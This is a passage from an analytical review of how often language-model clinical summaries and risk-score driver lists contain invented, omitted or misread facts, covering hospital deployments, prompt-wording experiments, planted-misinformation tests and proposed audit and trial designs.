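However, errors in the same note may not be independent. A model that misreads a diagnosis may repeat it in the history, the assessment and the plan, and a confusing record may cause several errors. The rate per sentence determines the average of 0.44 errors per note, but not how many notes contain errors. If each affected note had three errors, only 15% of notes would be affected.

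In Hegselmann and colleagues' data, errors were somewhat clustered within summaries. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate in every summary, the variance of the number of errors per summary would be about equal to the mean. For the Llama 2 model trained on cleaned examples, the mean was 1.55 and the variance about 4.0. With that mean, independent errors would leave about 21% of summaries error-free, whereas the negative binomial, a standard model of clustered counts, predicts about 39% with the same mean and variance. GPT-4 without examples showed no such clustering, but 20 summaries are too few to rule it out.

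| Study | Model | Who checked | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, emergency visits | GPT-4 | Two trainee doctors per summary | Summaries with a hallucination | 42% |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | GPT-4, no examples | Two medical students | Unsupported or wrong passages per summary | 0.45 |
| Williams and colleagues, hospital stays | GPT-4 Turbo | Two hospital doctors per account | Hallucinations per account | 0.23 |
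| Small and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after editing | Two hospital doctors per pair | Comparisons in which the doctor's text had less confabulation | 26% |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | One oncologist | Answers with a clinically significant error | 2.9% |

The figures can't be ranked directly, and some are closer than they look. In the second row, GPT-4's 0.45 passages per summary means nine passages in 20 summaries, so up to 45% of the summaries could have been affected.

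The number of checkers matters too. In Hegselmann's study, only 59% of the passages on the two students' final list for the generated summaries had been marked by both of them. One student, working alone, would have missed about 30% of that list.

### When an inference counts as an error

Hegselmann and colleagues accepted general advice that wasn't in the notes, such as taking medications as prescribed, but the emergency reviewers at UCSF recorded three hallucinations for plans to continue medications as prescribed.

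*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that a literal standard is wrong for clinical notes, because doctors are supposed to interpret what patients tell them. Its rates of 35% and 9% come from two versions of an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, applied to notes from 100 consultations. The strict version, which accepted only explicit statements, produced the 35%. The lenient version also allowed synonyms and inferences and could look up medical terms. Its rate of 9.1% was close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

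The agreement is encouraging, but it is between averages, so the judge and the annotators could each have flagged about a tenth of the claims without flagging the same ones. Only part of the fall from 35% to 9% is due to inference. In the paper's worked example, the lenient judge accepted ten claims that the strict judge rejected. Five of these only changed the wording, such as "emesis" for vomiting or the generic name lisinopril for the brand Zestril, and shouldn't be counted as inventions.

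The example also includes two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the sample note printed in the appendix, so catching them is weak evidence that the lenient judge still detects invented facts.

Diagnoses are the hard cases. In the sample consultation, a man describes burning stomach pain after meals and six months of almost daily ibuprofen. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers but never says that the man has an ulcer. The model's note lists "Peptic ulcer disease". This is reasonable as a working diagnosis in a note that the same doctor will read and sign, though adding "likely" would have been better.

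The inferred diagnosis is less reasonable as a driver of a risk estimate. Suppose a model estimates the man's risk of bleeding from the gut within a year and lists both daily ibuprofen and peptic ulcer disease. The ulcer was inferred partly from the ibuprofen, so a reader who treats them as separate reasons counts the ibuprofen twice. The reader may also assume that somebody has confirmed the ulcer.

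This may do little harm on average. For example, if an ulcer doubles the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, and the inference is right for 80% of such patients, their average risk is 1.8%, so a stated risk of 2% for all of them is only slightly too high. But for one patient in five the stated risk is double the true one, and the output doesn't identify those patients.

Reassuring phrases need the same care. The lenient judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the consultation contains no vital signs. This stock phrase from clinical notes would become a reason to lower the man's estimated risk if it appeared in a list of negative drivers.

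The sample note also records "smoked for about fifteen years" as 15 pack-years. A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, but the man never says how much he smoked. US guidelines recommend lung cancer screening for people aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The man quit about ten years ago. At a pack a day he would fall short of 20 pack-years, but at two packs he would have 30 and could qualify. The note gives his age as 54, which isn't in the transcript either, although it may have come from his chart. The worked example doesn't assess either number.

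An inference that most doctors would accept can still be wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, a model wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". A reviewer with the full record saw that the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose of metformin and hadn't yet had the repeat blood test. Worsening diabetes, unlike tolerating metformin, would be a risk factor for many outcomes.

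*Beyond Literal Summarization* is therefore right about synonyms, and largely right about notes that a doctor will sign. An audit of a risk score's drivers should also accept synonyms, but it should report inferred facts separately from stated and invented ones. The model could list its evidence, such as "daily ibuprofen, burning pain after meals", and mark any diagnosis based on it as an inference.

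### From summaries to driver lists

None of these audits gives a rate for invented drivers. More than half of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations in the emergency summaries concerned plans and advice, which don't belong in a driver list. Only six concerned something other than plans or blanked-out words, but that count does not show how often a driver list would contain an invention.

The true rate could be higher. A model prompted for drivers has to list facts that raise or lower a risk, and once it has written "High", it has to list something in support. Coded histories also leave more to infer than a doctor's note, which usually explains why the patient is taking a drug. On the other hand, a few strings copied from the history leave less room for invention than the 235 words of a typical GPT-4 emergency summary.

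The omission rates are no easier to apply to driver lists. The reviewers judged whether a fact belonged in a general account of the visit, but whether it belongs in a driver list depends on the outcome. Leaving out estrogen use, for example, is serious if the outcome is a blood clot but trivial if it is a wrist fracture.

A direct audit would be straightforward to run. Two clinicians would compare the list with the record and label each driver as stated, inferred, absent or contradicted. They would also note important facts that the list left out. The results should include both the share of drivers in each group and the share of patients with at least one absent or contradicted driver, since neither figure can be calculated from the other.

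Such an audit would need more than 100 patients to measure how often the most serious errors occur. At UCSF, 42 of 100 summaries were affected, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 52%, which is precise enough for a rough comparison of models. Only one of the 100 summaries contained an invented stroke, so the true rate of errors that serious could be anywhere from less than one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

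## What happens when hospitals use these tools

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint about a summary tool at Mount Sinai, a group of seven hospitals in New York. The tool, IP Insights, summarizes a patient's notes inside the record. It is made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that 11.79% of the facts in the summaries were hallucinations and that the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average.

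The first figure, 11.79%, is the share of individual facts that were flagged, not the share of summaries with an error. The researchers' software split each summary into small facts, called atomic content units, and checked 40,452 of them from 671 summaries. That is about 60 facts per summary, of which about seven were flagged on average. The share of summaries with at least one flagged fact is probably far above 12%.

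The researchers also used software to detect which facts were unsupported. They developed it on 30 summaries, then compared its results with physicians' judgments on five others, which contained 295 facts. The results matched for all but nine facts (96.95% agreement). But if about 12% of the 295 facts were unsupported, there were only about 35 to find, and a detector that flagged nothing would have matched the physicians 88% of the time. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, and the same happened in the main sample, the true rate of unsupported facts would be nearer 9%. If all nine were unsupported facts that the software missed, it would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are also very few for a test covering seven hospitals.

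Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, but the method can't establish that, because a detector may flag reasonable inferences too. The detector can also be less accurate than the model it checks. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which covers summaries in use at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, considers cases where this may be true of an LLM judge.

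Stanford's hospitals use a tool called ChatEHR, which can give a model several years of a patient's history. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) also used software to check its summaries. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the retrieved source text didn't support it and as an inaccuracy if the text contradicted it. They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, about 2.3 in all, compared with seven at Mount Sinai. The detectors differ and the summaries may differ in length, so the gap doesn't prove that ChatEHR is more accurate.

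Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each consisting of an earlier summary and a regenerated one. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. New notes may explain some of the differences, and two summaries can differ without either being wrong. But a doctor who generates one summary can't know what the next would have included.

### Reading six notes in a hundred

The 5.8% is a share of notes, which may differ from the share of information because hospital notes repeat each other heavily. One good discharge summary can replace a week of daily entries. Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool is cherry-picking the record is therefore too strong, though cherry-picking is a real risk.

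Suppose a patient has 100 notes and the tool reads six of them, chosen at random. A diagnosis that doctors have copied into 50 notes has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of them. A fact in ten notes has a 48% chance, and a biopsy result in a single note has a 6% chance. Real tools don't choose at random, and a sensible rule would favour recent notes and discharge summaries. Even so, a tool that reads only a few notes will tend to pick up old, much-copied diagnoses and miss a new finding recorded only once.

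One reason a tool reads so little of a record is that its model accepts a limited amount of text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors at UC San Diego test an earlier Epic summary tool on recent patient records before the hospital introduced it. The notes and summary together were limited to 8,192 tokens, perhaps 6,000 words, and one doctor complained that this restricted a summary to two notes. The test took place in 2024 with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and newer models accept far more text. But Kahl and colleagues point out that longer inputs cost more and can confuse a model, so hospitals may still have reasons to supply only part of a record. At Stanford, users choose the time range and types of data before they start a ChatEHR session, so the model's input also depends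 on what the user thought to include.

A list of risk factors drawn from part of a patient's record can mislead even when the record supports every item. In a hypothetical case, a model estimates a woman's risk of a blood clot within the next year. Her record contains 100 notes, but the software gives the model only six, all from a hospital stay in March.

| Driver the model lists | Text in the six notes | Text in the other 94 |
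|---|---|---|
| Suspected pulmonary embolism (raises risk) | "Suspected pulmonary embolism" | A scan the next day found no clot |
| Immobile after hip surgery (raises risk) | "Immobile after hip surgery" | Walking unaided by May |
| No history of cancer (lowers risk) | "No history of cancer" | A biopsy in June found ovarian cancer |

The model copied all three drivers correctly, but all three are now wrong or out of date. The first two overstate her risk and the third understates it, so the score could still be close to the right value by luck. A reviewer who searched the full record for each driver would find it there, word for word. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have to look for later entries that correct or update the drivers.

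Negative drivers such as "no previous stroke" are especially unreliable because they depend on how thoroughly the patient's records were searched, whereas a single note can establish that a patient has had a stroke. A model can make an unsupported negative claim even when it has only a short note to read. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an advice tool in African primary care, describes a response that ruled out signs of dehydration although the clinician's note didn't mention hydration.

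A source-only instruction doesn't help with any of this. A model that followed "do not add external facts" perfectly would still produce the list in the table, because the scan and the biopsy are external to the text it received. The preference for Low in Gao and colleagues' prompt could worsen the problem, because six notes out of 100 may look like sparse evidence even when the patient's full record contains many warnings.

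Giving the tool the whole record wouldn't fix everything either. The San Diego doctors wrote comments on 147 summaries, and reviewers found in them 46 mentions of missing information but only five of hallucinated or erroneous information. Some of the missing facts were in notes that the tool had read. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which would matter for almost any estimate of her future health.

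### What doctors catch and what they miss

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department that tested whether doctors correct the errors in AI drafts. The researchers assigned 153 children either a discharge document assembled from a standard template or one drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, including 58 with AI drafts, of which doctors edited 48.

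| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Corrected by doctors | Share corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% (61–93%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% (13–48%) |

The intervals are rough, because several errors could come from the same draft or the same doctor, but the difference is large. A plausible reason is that an invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a doctor who glances back at the notes to check a wrongly expanded abbreviation will find the letters there and may read no further.

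A misread abbreviation could easily enter a list of drivers. "PE" can mean physical examination or pulmonary embolism, and only the second is a reason to worry about another clot. In the African study, evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses, and 14 of these involved misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded abbreviations. One response expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision".

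The errors that remained after review in the emergency trial seem to have done little harm. Assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. But the trial had only 58 AI-drafted records, so the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 5%. Neither correction rate covers omissions, which are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

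In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, hospital doctors used a different tool to draft discharge summaries during their normal work. epocrates reports that the doctors used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. They also gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, for which TechTarget reports omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The doctors rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm.

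That 2% is hard to reconcile with the 0.73 hallucinations per summary in ChatEHR, at the same institution. Doctors may overlook some errors, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference, since the doctors in the emergency trial removed most unsupported additions. The discharge tool may produce fewer unsupported statements, and the software that checks ChatEHR may count statements that a doctor would consider too trivial to report. A direct comparison would require applying both methods to the same summaries.

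Outside a study, doctors may check less carefully. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals reported checking an average of 70% of AI-written documents line by line. Those who trusted the output more checked less completely, and 64% of respondents had come across a clinically relevant error. Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished computer output and overlook its mistakes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the trainee doctors in Small and colleagues' editing experiment changed less of the AI drafts than of the doctors' drafts, even though the AI drafts contained more errors.

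Careful checking also uses up the time the tool is meant to save. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough. The pilot didn't clearly reduce their mental workload.

Hospitals can't assume that doctors will report the errors they notice. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Belgian university hospital that began with 28 physicians and grew to 1,028 users. Feedback fell as use became routine. Yuksel thinks that people stop reporting errors, although the drop could also mean there were fewer of them. He recommends adding automated monitoring to user feedback.

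### Drafts that beat the doctors' own

Two studies from late 2026 are much more favourable to the models. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on five London hospitals, and an article in the newspaper Newsday (Spangler, 2026) on work at Stony Brook University in New York.

| | London | Stony Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective review of 1,294 summaries | Retrospective review of 60 cases, mostly long stays |
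| Model | GPT-4o mini, 645 summaries | GPT-5.2 |
| Comparator | 649 summaries by doctors | Summaries by doctors |
| Main result | Sign-off with few or no edits 22.2 percentage points more likely for the model | Reviewers preferred the model's version 95% of the time |
| Safety | Potential-harm score of 3 or more: 26.2% for the model, 45.1% for doctors | Fewer relevant omissions by the model, no significant difference in potential harm |

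The London reviewers also scored the plans for care after discharge, and 26.8% of the model's summaries reached a harm score of 3 or more, compared with 51.5% of the doctors'. These large differences come from comparing the summaries with the full records, and they show how weak the usual standard is. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* explains that writing the summary often falls to one clinician, who has to gather details from admission notes, ward rounds and test results.

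But a model that beats tired doctors can still be unsafe to leave unchecked. About one in four of the London model's summaries reached the higher harm score. That score combines missing and incorrect information, so a model that left out much less could score better even if it invented more. The median stay was only three days, which also makes it easier to cover the whole record. Stony Brook tested a newer model on longer stays, and its result for omissions is encouraging, but sixty cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference in harm.

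The favourable results don't contradict the emergency trial. The London and Stony Brook studies compared finished texts, while the emergency trial measured whether doctors caught errors in drafts during a shift. A hospital could adopt a model that writes better drafts than its doctors and still find that most of the misread abbreviations go uncorrected. The Stony Brook researchers say that clinicians should continue to verify the summaries.

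### Correcting a driver does not correct the score

A doctor can correct a discharge summary by deleting an invented stroke from it, but if the doctor deletes the stroke from a list of the factors behind a risk score, a score of 0.40 stays at 0.40, whether or not the stroke affected it.

Rerunning the model after correcting a disputed fact is a poor way to find out whether that fact affected the score. If repeated runs vary as much as the summaries at Mount Sinai did, a drop from 0.40 to 0.30 could come from the correction or from chance. The doctor would need several runs with and without the disputed fact, and is unlikely to have time for that in a busy clinic.

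For the same reason, the 11.79% from Mount Sinai can't serve as an error rate for risk scores. Seven unsupported facts about follow-up appointments might not change a score, while one invented cancer could double it. Some errors in risk assessment also wouldn't count as unsupported facts, because the tool misinterprets something that is in the record. In the African study, the tool treated a recorded oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, where the clinic was, at about 1,800 metres.

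MDedge's *AI in Medicine* describes a similar error in an early test of a summary tool. The tool recorded slight rises in prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, as progression of the patient's cancer, although such rises can be normal variation. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, caught the mistake because he reviews all his notes after a visit. If the tool had produced a risk score instead, "disease progression" would have strongly influenced it, and Parikh would have had to question the score as well as the phrase.

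A hospital that wants an error rate for a risk score has to test the score itself. Stanford already does something close to this for its automations, which run a fixed prompt on many patients' records for tasks such as deciding who is eligible for transfer. Shah and colleagues build a test set of patient records and clinician-checked answers for each automation, and rerun it whenever the underlying model changes. In daily use, clinicians also record whether they agree with the model's recommendation and whether they found errors in its reasoning. A test set for a risk score would also need a record of what later happened to each patient and a clinician's list of the facts that should have counted.

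## Controlled tests of prompt wording on clinical tasks

A test set like the ones at Stanford can show that a prompt works well enough to use, but not which of its lines are responsible. Identifying them requires changing the wording, rerunning the prompt on the same patients and counting the errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, compared 18 configurations of a system that writes a doctor's note from a consultation transcript. To their knowledge, it was the largest manual evaluation of such notes at the time.

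### Eighteen ways to write a note

Each configuration covered 25 primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two per note. They marked a note sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant transcript sentence as an omission if the note left it out. Errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment counted as major. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

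The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and rated 44% of the hallucinations as major. They found omissions in 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences and rated 17% of the omissions as major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. A prompt that prevented every hallucination would therefore have left more than three-quarters of the major errors in place.

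Some examples in the study's *Supplementary materials* would matter in a risk score. One note left out that a patient with chest pain smoked about two packs a day. Another recorded "No other significant symptoms" for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot. A third described chest pain as "possibly stress related", a link the doctor in the transcript never made.

The 1.47% is an average over good and bad configurations, so it is not the error rate of any one prompt. One configuration produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, and in another, clinicians wrote the notes. The consultations were mock consultations recorded for research, and a doctor-patient conversation is a very different source from a list of coded diagnoses. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

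All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which develops note-writing software, and their first two prompts came from its product. The doctors who marked the notes were volunteers paid £5 a note, but the company's senior clinicians made the final decision on what counted as an error.

### The same ban, with different results

The table shows five of the configurations, each with 25 notes.

| Configuration | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
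|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: structured prompt | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| Experiment 8: structured prompt, revised | 1 major, some minor | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 5: facts extracted first | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| Experiment 6: JSON output, first version | 4 in all | 61 | 130 |
| Experiment 11: JSON output, last version | 3 in all, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

The prompts for experiments 3 and 8 both contain the line "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT", so that line doesn't explain why the notes improved. Asgari and colleagues credit the revised style rules and a new option to record a problem's status as "unknown". They aimed to change one thing at a time, but the revised prompt also had a different template. It also omitted the earlier prompt's warning that every decision was a matter of life or death and its rule against linking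 causes to conditions unless the doctor had done so.

The fall from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence that the revised prompt reduced hallucinations. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The fall in omissions, from 138 to 84, is much harder to attribute to chance. The new style rules may explain it, because they list particular things to record, such as drug allergies, doses and symptoms that the patient denied. One of the major omissions in the supplement was a patient's statement that they had no allergies, which a rule in the revised prompt covers.

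The experiments with JSON output show the same pattern. Their prompts all contain the line "Only include information strictly mentioned in the transcript", and the largest addition was again the list of style rules. Major omissions fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations went from four to three. According to the supplement, some of the later changes, including reworded descriptions of the JSON fields, were meant to keep out information from beyond the transcript. These changes are the closest the study comes to strengthening a source-only instruction. But the first 25 notes contained only four hallucinations, so even a very effective change would have been hard to detect.

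For a risk score, naming the facts to look for may well help more than another general warning. A prompt for stroke risk could require the patient's age, any previous stroke and any diabetes, and allow "not recorded" as an answer for each. The model would then work from a fixed list, which is what makes a calculator dependable. Allowing "not recorded" would also give the model an alternative to a false denial. About 30% of the hallucinations in the study were negations, statements that wrongly denied something clinically relevant.

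Asking for more can also increase hallucinations. Compared with the company's original prompt, experiment 8 reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. Having the model review and revise its own draft led to slightly fewer major omissions and minor hallucinations than in experiment 8. Clinicians' notes had fewer omissions but slightly more major hallucinations than the notes from experiment 8, a result similar to that of the comparison of hospital summaries at UCSF.

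In all these comparisons, Asgari and colleagues tested prompts on the same transcripts and used the results of each experiment to design the next. A prompt revised to fix the faults in those 25 consultations will probably do less well on new ones.

### Extracting the facts first

In experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short, separate facts, a step called atomisation, and then wrote the note from those facts. Hallucinations rose from nine in experiment 3 to 54, and major omissions nearly doubled. The results were also worse than with the company's original prompt. Asgari and colleagues considered the increase too large for the method to be useful and didn't put it through a safety assessment.

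The paper doesn't explain the increase, but the study's design suggests a cause. The second step worked from the list of facts instead of the transcript, so it couldn't recover anything the first step had dropped or check for errors the first step had made. Short facts also lose their context. Suppose a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers, "Not since Tuesday." If the first step records "no chest pain", the second will write that the patient denies chest pain, omitting a recent symptom. When the facts no longer connect, the model may also supply its own connection.

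Asgari and colleagues call their extraction step a chain-of-thought prompt, the usual name for a prompt that has a model work through intermediate steps before answering. Kim and colleagues found that such prompts reduced hallucinations on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions designed to provoke false answers. Models that were recent at the time, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, already did well and improved moderately but consistently with step-by-step reasoning. Older models often did less well at baseline, and some benefited from reasoning, web search or a different system prompt.

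The two results are compatible. When a model reasons through a medical question, it still has the question in its context when it answers, whereas in experiment 5 the intermediate text replaced the source. Med-HALT also tests whether answers are true, not whether they are faithful to a patient's record. A model could score very well on it and still attribute an unrecorded transient ischaemic attack to the invented stroke patient.

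Kim and colleagues also found that retrieved documents helped less when a model struggled to reconcile them with its stored knowledge. A patient's record can also conflict with stored knowledge, for example when the patient has a disease at an unusual age.

A developer who wants a model to reason about risk should therefore leave the full record in the prompt when the model writes its answer. Even then, reasoning can make its risk estimate too extreme, as it did in Jang and colleagues' intensive-care tests.

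### When the false fact is in the record

A source-only instruction relies on the source being right. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the source is wrong. They wrote 300 short patient cases, had physicians validate them, and planted one fabricated detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. They ran the cases through six models under three conditions (default settings, a cautionary prompt, and a temperature of 0), producing 5,400 outputs. They counted an output as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

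According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the caution was one added line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, also with one mitigation prompt.

| Model | Took up the false detail by default | With the cautionary prompt |
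|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

One line in a prompt can make a large difference, but the average error rate fell by only a third, and GPT-4o still adopted the false detail in nearly a quarter of cases. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default and much better with the mitigation prompt. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without adding the prompt might have ended up with more of these errors.

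Changing the temperature did not significantly improve the results. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely one. If the most likely continuation is an explanation of a made-up disease, removing the randomness makes the model produce that explanation more reliably.

The instruction "do not add external facts" would not solve this problem, because the false detail is already in the supplied text. A model that copied a fabricated test result into its list of drivers would be faithful to the record, and a program that searched the record for the exact string would pass it. The instruction could even make the problem worse, because recognising that a laboratory test doesn't exist takes medical knowledge from outside the record, which a strict reading of the instruction rules out.

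The two instructions are in tension because one tells the model to rely only on the record and the other tells it that the record may be wrong. A prompt could combine them by forbidding new facts about the patient while requiring the model to flag any entry that looks wrong, but neither study tested that combination.

Errors in real records are also harder to spot than made-up terms. If somebody enters another patient's stroke in the chart of a 71-year-old with atrial fibrillation, medical knowledge alone won't reveal the error, because a stroke is plausible in such a patient. A model made more likely to question the record might reject the entry, but it might equally reject a stroke that really happened. A fair test of the caution would include cases with rare but genuine findings, to see how often models wrongly reject them.

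In a later study with more realistic material, the Mount Sinai group tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (February 2026) reports that the models can repeat false medical claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, which covers the same study, reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

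### Facts without interpretation

Some prompts ban external facts and also forbid the model to interpret the facts it finds. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* measured how this affects prediction on 15 tasks from EHRSHOT, the Stanford dataset that Gao and colleagues also used. GPT-5 mini first wrote a full summary of each patient's record, listing risk factors, protective factors and unknowns and weighing them against each other. The researchers compared this summary with a stripped version and a basic version. The model made the stripped version by editing the interpretation out of the full summary. For the basic version, the prompt said "ONLY list factual evidence in the EHR" (the electronic health record) and banned any weighing of that evidence. As in Gao and colleagues' pipeline, a separately trained classifier made the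 prediction from the summary.

One printed summary, about a 72-year-old woman's risk of low blood sodium, shows what the stripping removes. According to her record, her sodium had fallen from 138 to 131 over 24 days, and she had started hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, 12 days before the prediction. The summary adds that this type of drug lowers sodium most in the first week or two, which is general medical knowledge and explains why the start date matters.

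Such explanations helped most when the classifer had few patients to learn from. With ten patients who had the outcome and ten who didn't, the full summaries gave an average AUROC of 0.701, compared with about 0.60 for a model that counts coded events, and removing the interpretation noticeably reduced accuracy. With all the training patients, the full summaries reached 0.772, and removing the interpretation barely reduced accuracy. A classifier with enough examples can learn from the data that a recent prescription for this drug often precedes low sodium.

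A chatbot that writes its own risk score has no local patients to learn from, so a ban on interpretation might hurt its predictions most. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because a classifier made all the predictions. Such a chatbot could also weigh the facts without writing down how, and the ban would then hide its reasoning from the doctor without removing it.

The stripped version probably understates how much interpretation contributes, because GPT-5 mini chose the sodium results and the new drug for their relevance to the outcome before it deleted the sentence linking them. For the basic version, the model had to choose facts without being allowed to weigh them. That version can also leave out useful cues, such as a note that an important test is missing.

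The experiment measured predictive performance, so it can't show whether a facts-only prompt reduces unsupported statements. It does give a reason not to ban all use of medical knowledge. It would be better to reserve the driver fields for facts copied from the record and let the justification explain why those facts matter, without adding new facts about the patient.

### How to test the instruction by itself

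None of these studies tested the effect of adding or removing a source-only instruction on patient records while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Asgari and colleagues kept one in both prompts they compared most closely, and Gao and colleagues removed theirs along with most of the rest of the prompt. General benchmarks test how well models keep to a supplied text, but mostly outside medicine.

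Hospital developers have little reason to test a prompt instruction on its own, since they usually add several safeguards at once. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system whose prompt supplies every number the model should need and tells it to add nothing else. The system also uses a low temperature and a filter that rejects any number it can't trace to the prompt. If the system rarely shows an invented number, the low temperature and the filter may be entirely responsible, with the instruction having no effect.

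Developers of a nursing handover tool in Taiwan tried a similar ban after their model produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, they restricted the model to the supplied input, prohibited new values and inferences, and had nurses check every note. They still considered the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so the tool now displays those directly from the record. That decision was sensible, but the paper doesn't report error counts from before and after the ban.

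The missing trial needs only two arms, both using the same records, the same version of the same model and the same request for a risk score, drivers and justification. Only one arm's prompt would contain "Do not add external facts". Each record would go through both prompts to cancel out differences between patients, and each prompt would run several times per record to measure how much the output varies by chance.

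A clean test of the ban would start from a prompt with no other rule against additions, because such a rule could hide the ban's effect. In Gao and colleagues' prompt, the substring rule already forbids most invented drivers, so deleting the ban might change nothing, even if the ban would work well without that rule. The prompts in Asgari and colleagues' experiments 3 and 8 have the same problem because they repeat the ban in different words a few lines later.

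Clinicians who don't know which prompt produced an output would audit the drivers using the method proposed above for driver lists. They would also check the justification, counting new claims about the patient separately from general medical statements. The main result would be the share of patients with at least one absent or contradicted driver. Omissions need counting too, because a model can avoid inventing drivers by listing fewer. If the patients' outcomes are known, the researchers could also compare AUROC and calibration to see whether the instruction improves the list but makes the score worse.

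The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common invented drivers are. If the instruction cut the share of affected patients from 20% to 10%, a trial with about 200 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one output per prompt and errors that occur independently in the two arms. If it cut the share from 4% to 2%, the trial would need about 1,150 patients for the same chance. Asgari and colleagues used 25 consultations per configuration, which is far too few to reach that chance in either case.

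The choice of records matters as much as their number. A model is less likely to invent risk factors when a detailed history already contains obvious ones. The trial should therefore include sparse histories and patients whose drugs suggest an unrecorded diagnosis, like the man on metformin, because the instruction could make a difference in these cases. The trial would also need to be repeated on more than one model, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded so differently to a cautionary prompt that results from one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

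Testing models on a separate set of records with planted errors, with and without the instruction, would show whether the instruction makes them accept more false entries. Omar and colleagues' results make this side effect plausible. If it occurred, a hospital would have to weigh those errors against the invented facts that the instruction prevents.

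## General benchmarks of answering only from a supplied text

Outside medicine, researchers have told models to answer thousands of questions using only a supplied text, then counted how often the answers went beyond it. These benchmarks can't replace the missing clinical trial, because the researchers didn't run the same questions without the instruction. But the benchmarks cover far more models than the clinical prompt tests do. They also measure how often a model refuses a question that the text does answer. Such refusals usually increase as unsupported answers decrease.

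### How stored knowledge gets into the answer

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word:

P(next word | instruction, text, question, answer so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, which contain its stored knowledge. The instruction is part of the input, so it can make an answer from stored knowledge less likely, but it does not change θ. Switching θ off would not help either, because the model needs the same weights to read English.

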